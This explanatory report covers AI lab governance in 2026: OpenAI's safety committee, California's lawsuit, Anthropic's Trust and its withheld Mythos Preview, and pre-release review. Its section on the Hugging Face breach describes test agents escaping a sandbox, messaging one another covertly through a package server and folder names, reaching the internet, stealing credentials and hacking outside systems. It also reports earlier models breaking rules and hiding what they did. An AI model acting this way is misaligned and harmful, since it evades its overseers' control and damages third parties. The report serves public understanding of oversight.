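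One of those hires was Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders* reported that he was joining the nonprofit to lead AI safety work. Not For Private Gain lists his job among the nonprofit's grant programmes, as head of "AI resilience", which means helping society cope with AI. That work is different from checking OpenAI's own models, so his hiring does not seem to answer the criticism.

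Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in similar terms at the Musk trial. When asked whether it had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd description, because the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety. But the question was about research, so his answer does not prove that the committee lacks help.

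The committee's directors could address this themselves. Under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. The board could therefore ask for a team of engineers to check the company's test results for the committee. The agreement that puts this into practice is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the board has made such a request.

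The makeup of the boards is another problem. In early September, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the nonprofit had needed to enforce the committee's contract against the company, those nine would have been on both sides of the dispute. Not For Private Gain also counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run Nubank and the bank BNY, which are both OpenAI customers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected their appointment to a possible stock-market listing in 2027.

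On paper, the overlap should not affect safety decisions, because the directors may consider only the mission, whichever board they are acting for. The attorneys general also required directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their separate duties, given by the company's own chief compliance officer with outside lawyers. In practice, though, a director who spends one meeting planning a stock-market listing may find it hard to ignore the listing in the next.

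OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" issue, and it has not published the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

The coalition's more urgent question was what the committee knew about the events of July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks, but it is not known whether anyone told the committee. The agreements give the committee oversight of development as well as release, so it could have demanded stronger safeguards if it had known. According to InternetUA, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach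 to safety.

### OpenAI's response and the October deadlines

OpenAI's general answer to doubts about its structure, given in *Built to benefit everyone*, is that the nonprofit controls the business and that the two have the same mission. After the breach, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. It also announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

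These assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs, and may talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for success. If the assessors' findings reach Kolter's committee, its members will depend less on what management tells them.

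The memorandum gave OpenAI one year to appoint a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano is a researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop a standard method of training chatbots from human ratings. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised CAISI.

*Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that Christiano also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Christiano added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism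 of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by results it could verify.

The OpenAI Report Card, published for the agreement's first anniversary, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent, because nine of the eleven directors still sat on both boards. That is true of the full board, but the effect on the committee could be larger, since it is small and Christiano has the technical knowledge to question a test result. A committee with two members who owe nothing to the company's shareholders is also harder for management to ignore.

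OpenAI also promised to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. According to Not For Private Gain, it had not published one by early September 2026, but the group expected the first soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. No report seems to have appeared by early December. The memorandum sets no date, so OpenAI might argue that it can report on its first year after the year ends. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to explain in the report when and how the committee had delayed releases, what staff the committee had, and what it knew before the Hugging Face breach.

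### California goes to court

Without waiting for the report, Bonta's office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists both the nonprofit and the company as defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. What OpenAI said in its regular meetings with Bonta's office is not public, so it is unclear whether the office had learned any of this from those meetings before the investigation.

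The claims Xinhua describes rest on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to companies that were never charities. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a court accepts that argument, even voluntary commitments like those in the Preparedness Framework could be risky for a company to break.

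In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson said OpenAI had made an extensive and open effort to address the problem and would keep working with California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office.

Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would be small for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March. The court order he is requesting matters more because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests unreleased models. The memorandum gave that power to the safety committee but not to the attorney general.

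## Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general release. In the company's own tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and worked out how to exploit them. Anthropic had more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, when it held back GPT-2 based mostly on a forecast of how people might misuse it. Neither the law nor Anthropic's own safety framework required the company to withhold Mythos Preview, so the decision lay with its managers unless someone could overrule them.

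### From a 24-hour review to Project Glasswing

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company for the first time set aside 24 hours to check an early version for signs that it might act against its developers' intentions, before staff across the company could use it. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's computer systems once employees connected it to them. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

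A day is not long to study a new model, and Anthropic later learned things that make the result less reassuring. Late in its evaluation, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. It had also been at risk of relying too heavily on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. (In November 2026 Anthropic pledged a longer wait before one kind of internal use.)

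On 7 April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) along with the card. The update covers the risk of the model causing harm on its own initiative inside the company. Staff were using the model heavily to write code and generate data, sometimes with little human involvement. It was not permitted to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of the things Anthropic worried about, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or corrupting later models' training data. Earlier versions had sometimes broken rules to finish a difficult task and, in rare cases, had hidden what they did.

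Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said the same level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. It redacted parts of the public version, but gave its technical staff the full text and promised it to some outside reviewers.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. Without human guidance, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. These are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A browser's maker could use the model to find and repair such flaws, but a criminal could use it to find the same flaws and attack the browser's users.

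Anthropic chose a limited release of Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could start using the model before attackers. A general release would have given it to both on the same day. Anthropic offered the model to a group of launch partners and 40 more organisations for cybersecurity work only. The company made this decision itself, whereas the US government forced the withdrawal of two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June.

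The plan depended on Anthropic's lead over its rivals, because defenders benefit from a head start only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. The plan also left Anthropic to decide whose software mattered most. An organisation outside the project could not run the model on its own code, however many people relied on it.

Outside testers, including government organisations, examined the model before the announcement, and Anthropic took their results into account. In describing the release, Anthropic writes only that "we decided", so it is unclear which managers took part or whether any disagreed.

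### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company states in a footnote to the card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The reason seems to be that the policy covers other dangers. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under it for four of them:

- Help with making known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought its safeguards kept the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible".
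- Help with inventing new weapons of this kind. It thought the risk would stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.
- Harmful actions by the model itself, which it rated very low but higher than before.
- Automated research. The threshold is a model that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

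Cyberattacks are not on the list, although Dario Amodei has named them among the four risks over which a government should be able to block a model. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its own rules required. But if its managers had wanted to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, the policy would apparently have allowed it.

Under the policy, specialists write up their findings about a model, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then makes "the ultimate determination" of how the model changes the company's latest published risk assessment. This determination is about risk, and someone must still decide whether to release the model, even if the officer finds the risks low, as happened here.

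Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3 of the policy, adopted in February 2026. Earlier versions required the company to decide whether each model needed the safeguards of a particular "AI Safety Level", so it designed its tests to give a yes or no answer for each threshold. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed the thresholds, but it no longer ties them to levels. It now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models together, and adds a discussion whenever a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last report.

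Readers can learn more from an overall assessment than from a list of thresholds, especially now that models get top marks on many of the tests with clear scores. But it is harder to hold a company to an overall assessment, because outsiders can check whether a model passed a test but have much less evidence to examine when the company says the overall risk is low. Anthropic concedes that its judgments increasingly rest on subjective evidence, such as what its own staff say about working with the model.

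In February, Anthropic also changed its policy on pausing work on dangerous models. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, cite a Wall Street Journal report from 24 February, the day Mythos Preview went into internal use. According to the report, Anthropic had previously paused work on a model that it could classify as dangerous, but would no longer do so if a competitor released a comparable or better one. The change probably made no difference to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic considered its risks under the policy low. It could matter a great deal for a later model, because a competitor's release would remove Anthropic's commitment to pause.

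### A late risk discussion

Critics soon accused Anthropic of missing deadlines in version 3.0 of its policy. The new version required Anthropic to publish a discussion of a significantly more capable model when it "publicly" deployed that model. It also required a discussion within 30 days of internal use if the model posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began and weeks after its launch partners had received the model.

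The complaint about the launch partners is the stronger of the two. In the card, Anthropic quotes the rule on public deployment to explain why it is discussing the model's risks, which suggests that it counted Project Glasswing as a public deployment. The critics saw no principled reason to count sharing the model with 40 more organisations but not sharing it with the launch partners. If both counted, the discussion of risks was due weeks earlier.

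Another outside reader replied that most people would take "public deployment" to mean that a member of the public could use the model. Only the chosen organisations could use it. If so, the awkward passage in the card might be left over from an earlier card, or from a time when Anthropic still planned a general release. This is plausible, but one critic answered that Anthropic should not get the benefit of the doubt over ambiguous promises it wrote itself.

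The complaint about internal use depends on whether a risk that is "very low, but higher than for previous models" counts as significant. The policy did not define "significant" or set a date by which Anthropic had to decide. A revision on 2 April changed the comparison from the company's public models to models covered by an earlier Risk Report, but any 30-day deadline would already have passed in late March.

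Even the person who raised these complaints thought the details mattered little for the danger from AI, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. But the complaints do show that the policy, which had rules for internal use and public deployment, did not clearly cover a limited release like Mythos Preview's. Anthropic also decides how to interpret the policy. A missed deadline in this voluntary policy is probably not a breach of California's law, because Anthropic has a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

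### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board could have overruled the managers, and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of the directors. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it explained that ordinary company law pushes directors towards shareholders, who can elect, remove and sue them. Advanced AI could greatly help or harm people who own no shares and have no contract with the company. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law lets its board consider those people when deciding, for example, whether to release a system. The Trust was meant to give directors a reason to do so.

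The Trust holds Class T shares, which bring in no profit but let it elect and remove certain directors. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. Anthropic picked the first five, including Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2026.

The Trust's power grew in stages, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. At first it could choose one of five directors, and later three. The board then expanded to seven, with four seats for the Trust. An appointment in April 2026, the month of the Mythos announcement, completed this majority. Anthropic cannot easily dilute the majority, since Fried and Reiter found that the board can change size only if the Trust consents or fills at least half of any new seats.

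The majority was not fully independent of Anthropic's managers. Fried and Reiter list the Trust's four directors that April as Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Jay Kreps, a software executive; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive. To overrule the managers on Mythos Preview, the other three would have needed a fourth vote from her or from a shareholder-elected director.

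Under Anthropic's charter at the time, certain matters might require the consent of either the investors' own director or 61% of the board, and four of the seven directors make up only 57%. An unpublished agreement with investors listed those matters, so it is unclear whether releases were among them.

The trustees cannot give orders to the company's staff. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published in 2023 soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, cited a spokesperson who said the Trust could not remove Anthropic's chief executive, its president or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* drew the same conclusion from the 2026 share prospectus. The trustees can, however, replace their directors with people who would dismiss the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the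 Trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat of the Altman affair at Anthropic.

The power to replace directors is a strong threat but a clumsy way to deal with a single release. OpenAI's safety committee can halt one model without replacing anyone, while Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade or replace their directors before the launch. The trustees are entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions but cannot veto them. Anthropic's directors may also weigh profit against safety however they think best, whereas OpenAI's must ignore shareholders' interests on questions of safety.

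Trustees reportedly encouraged the limited rollout of Mythos Preview. If so, they knew about the model before the public did, and their advice matched what management did. The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen if the trustees wanted to hold back a model and management wanted to sell it.

The trustees would probably need help to judge the evidence in a dispute like that. In January 2026 the three trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. By late October Cuéllar had left, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined, and one seat was empty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz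 thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four is known for AI safety research, unlike Christiano.

### The case for letting shareholders overrule the Trust

Anthropic also gave shareholders a way to overrule the trustees. Under its "failsafe" provisions, a large enough majority can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic explained in 2023 that the Trust was an experiment and that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who helped design the Trust, describe the provisions in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a safeguard for shareholders against the trustees' actions.

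Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think the designers were right to include what they call a "kill switch". They argue that a company can tie managers' pay to profit because it can measure profit, but no pay scheme can reward trustees for good work because nobody can measure how well they are serving humanity. In their view, the trustees would answer only to themselves if shareholders couldn't remove them either.

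The usual worry is that such people will do too little, giving way to founders, investors and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter agree, but add that such people may also do too much, hurting both investors and their own cause. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, independent directors kept the power to protect its "social mission", even against Unilever's wishes.

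The arrangement worked quietly for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made its ice cream in Israel. The decision harmed Unilever. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream indefinitely, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

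Fried and Reiter see Altman's dismissal in 2023 as the same kind of failure. The board lost the fight, and some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. Fried and Reiter know of no other company where people whom investors could not remove had a mission so sharply at odds with profit. They argue that a kill switch would make trustees hesitate to do something that most shareholders strongly opposed, and would let shareholders remove the trustees if they did it anyway.

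They also argue that shareholders would probably not use the switch if humanity were actually in danger. Most would not object to a delay, and any who did might fear public anger or government intervention.

This last step seems the weakest, because it assumes that shareholders would recognise the danger. Most of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company. If trustees blocked a model because of test results too sensitive to publish, shareholders would see a delay and a falling share price, but not the results. OpenAI's board had a similar problem in 2023, when it dismissed Altman without giving the public any examples of his conduct.

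Two failures are also a small sample, as the paper acknowledges, and a boycott over a foreign conflict has little in common with a decision to hold back a model. The paper's argument about competition applies more directly to Mythos Preview. If one company gives up a profitable product for its mission, rivals without such trustees will rush to sell it. Trustees who block a release may therefore gain the public only a short delay.

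*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before Anthropic published the Trust's terms, objects that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust under conditions that outsiders could not check. Anthropic was offering the Trust as a reason to believe it would put safety ahead of profit, but it had not shown that the Trust could act against shareholders' wishes.

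When Fried and Reiter wrote their paper in May 2026, Anthropic still had not revealed the size of the majority needed to remove the Trust. If a few large investors could reach it together, trustees would have to keep those investors happy. If it took nearly everyone, the founders, who each owned slightly less than 2% of the company, could have blocked the removal by refusing to join.

Fried and Reiter agree with the critics that the override weakens the Trust and makes the trustees more likely to do too little, but they disagree about whether its benefits justify this. On releases, the critics have the stronger argument. A trustee worried about losing the job will find it hardest to object when a model is most profitable, because that is when a delay would cost shareholders most.

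The public has little legal recourse if the trustees fail in their duty. Under the Trust's terms, groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can sue to enforce it. The Trust is not a charity, so it doesn't seem to answer to anyone like the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit.

### The founders' votes

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June, as Fortune (2026) reported in an article on Fried and Reiter's paper. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. It showed that the listing would change who could overrule whom, because Anthropic was creating five classes of shares:

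| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders as individuals | One per share, but at most 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
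| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The Class F share gives the founders far more votes than their ownership stakes would. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the seven founders' combined stake at about 10%. Issuing new shares cannot reduce their 50.1% of the vote. A majority of the seven decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

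The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders' share and the Class A shares together elect three directors, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the Trust elects the other four. The founders can therefore fill three seats whatever other shareholders want, but they cannot outvote the Trust's directors. If those four directors opposed a release, the founders would have to persuade one of them or get rid of the Trust.

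Whether the founders could remove the Trust depends on the majority required and on whether their special share counts towards that majority. Suppose, for illustration, that removal required 85% of all votes and the special share did count. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the votes held by others. The other holders could never remove the Trust without the founders, because together they would have only 49.9%. If the special share did not count, the founders would have little more influence than their ordinary shares gave them.

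Mowshowitz, who read the full prospectus, concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. Employees would vote with Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the override that Fried and Reiter defended as protection for investors now depends on the company's founders and employees.

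This makes the Trust safer from outside investors. A fund angry about a delayed model could not remove the trustees unless the founders and employees agreed. The Trust is less useful against the founders, who might want to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous. Employees would then be an important check. They would know more about the model than any outside shareholder, and those who had pledged their stock to charity might care less about the share price. But OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same.

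The revised prospectus in November kept the founders' 50.1% and the Trust's majority on the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reported that the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at an offer price of $83, above Anthropic's earlier range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81 billion, more than any previous listing.

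Anthropic's prospectus warned new shareholders about decisions like the one on Mythos Preview. It gave the model's limited release as an example of how the company restricts or delays new capabilities for safety reasons, and cautioned that the company's structure could lead to choices that conflict with investors' financial interests. It also said that holders of Class A shares generally cannot change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

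The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the committee's two members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Both sit on the board, which can overrule management, so they could take a concern about a model straight to the other directors.

The founders' special share will expire once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days, and the employees' Class E shares will expire with it. The board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so that shareholders cannot replace all their directors at once. The Trust's share does not expire, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share is gone.

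## Decisions before release and the Hugging Face breach

The disputes over GPT-2 and Mythos Preview were about when outsiders should be allowed to use a model. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in. The decisions that mattered were about training and testing, and OpenAI's staff made them weeks before the public learned of any problem.

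### Warnings in May and June

The models were running as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to control what they could reach. They could fetch software packages from an internal server, and they got out of the sandbox through that server.

Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk by OpenAI, that the trouble began the day after the company started training a new frontier model on 7 May. OpenAI had mistakenly given an agent a spreadsheet task that it could not finish without internet access. The agent attacked the package server to try to get online. It failed to get online, but it wrote a file to the server. Within days, other agents were leaving one another notes there, at first to ask for a missing biology file. On 26 May, agents reached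 the internet through a flaw in the server.

An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access at about that time, as OpenAI acknowledged in its August technical report on the incident. Whatever the team did in response, agents could still misuse the server a month later. In the meantime OpenAI had begun training another model, the prototype, to be unusually persistent and to work well with other agents.

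On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, got administrator control of the package server. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

That advice looks bad now, but it is understandable. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to test how well they could hack, so an alarm about hacking may have looked like an expected result. The warnings in May are harder to explain this way, because the first agents to misbehave had been working on a spreadsheet and a biology file.

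The agents carried on until they overloaded the server on 4 July. Responders then discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw in its product. This is the first disclosure to an outsider in OpenAI's account. Some OpenAI staff had by then known about the message board for almost six weeks, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it or understand how much the agents' communication mattered.

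### The restart and the breach

OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. In its account of that week, the company does not name the person who approved the restart. It had blocked the flaws it knew about. But the prototype had trained during the weeks when agents had a message board and unintended internet access, and closing those routes could not remove anything the prototype had learned from using them.

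By the next day, agents had built a new message board by putting messages in folder names, and they had regained internet access through a different flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the other agents.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over the weekend and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 records.

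Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI, this time because agents had broken further into its own research systems. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them, which meant the two companies were investigating the same incident.

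OpenAI blocked the hacking test from running on 20 July and told the public about the breach the next day, eight weeks after the internal team had noticed agents on the internet. In its announcement (2026), the company said it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on new security controls. By then, teams across the company were reporting to senior executives. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype.

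OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, has since found evidence that the agents hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, though there is no sign that they got in then. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* adds that OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

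Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic searched 141,000 of its test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Only the developers held the records that revealed these incidents, so outsiders mostly had to wait for them to check the records and publish what they found.

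### Why rules about releases start too late

Researchers had warned before the breach that internal use largely escapes review. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, made the general case in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They worried that a company might use a model with hidden aims for AI research, where the model could influence its successors. They also feared that a company could gain enormous power from its private systems without anyone outside noticing.

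The breach is good evidence for this argument's point about timing. A review before release would not have examined the prototype, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. Even for a model the company plans to sell, a review at the end of training comes after months in which the model has used tools, written code and perhaps attacked a computer system.

Sam Altman accepted much of this criticism in September, writing that safety frameworks had focused mainly on releasing finished models. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work will be safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. This moves the decision to an earlier and more useful point, but OpenAI still writes the argument, and someone has to be willing to reject it.

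The evidence for a widening private lead is more mixed. If a model doubled the pace of AI research, a company that kept it private for six months would make what had been a year's progress before any outsider tried the model. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that AI was much of the reason.

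In early December, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The newest was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But Fable 5.2 had come out on 9 November, so Anthropic might have been only a few weeks ahead of what the public could use. It was not necessarily ahead of its rivals, since OpenAI also had an unreleased model from November.

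Rules based on the amount of computing used in training may miss some of the most advanced models. The California and New York laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, but in the same article Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

### Secrecy, cost and too few reviewers

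Earlier review increases the risk of leaks because it gives more people access to a company's most valuable trade secrets, including its unfinished models and training methods.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company was doing what it claimed.

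Amodei wrote the essay because of the breach and the speed at which AI was helping to build AI. The breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic then chose METR and agreed terms with it. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. They cannot see users' data, legal material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can ask for redactions in categories fixed in advance.

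Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect and opening up is expensive and annoying. Still, METR saw internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, which is how the public knows how much faster the company's research has become. Evaluators with this much access can tell outsiders things that no test of a finished model would reveal, but they have no power to stop a training run.

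Reviews also slow work down and give rivals time to catch up. OpenAI said its emergency controls after the breach came "at the cost of research velocity". According to the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

The shortage of reviewers may be the hardest problem to fix. Anthropic's search for hacking incidents covered 141,000 test runs, far more than six people could read. METR is also one of the four organisations working inside OpenAI, and it helped investigate the breach, so much of the reviewing depends on one small non-profit. Reviewers could check a sample, use AI to search the records, or concentrate on the riskiest work, such as hacking tests with safeguards switched off. Any of these would have been better than the arrangement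 in May 2026, when OpenAI's own staff decided whether a warning mattered.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law and described what Anthropic would do without one. The law would require a risk assessment each time a company started training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

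Anthropic's best-known voluntary step was to delay training its next model. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security by January. Staff moved to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

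WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate the delay to dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

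Both assessments could be right. A six-week delay might erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor but do little to slow the field, because research continues while the training run is on hold. The forecast also leaves out the 18,000 security problems Anthropic fixed in that time. Those fixes could make a dangerous model harder to steal, even if it arrived on almost the same day.

Anthropic's other step got less attention but may have a larger effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. The rule applies to every such model, so the delays add up. Lifland estimates that if the rule stayed in force as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

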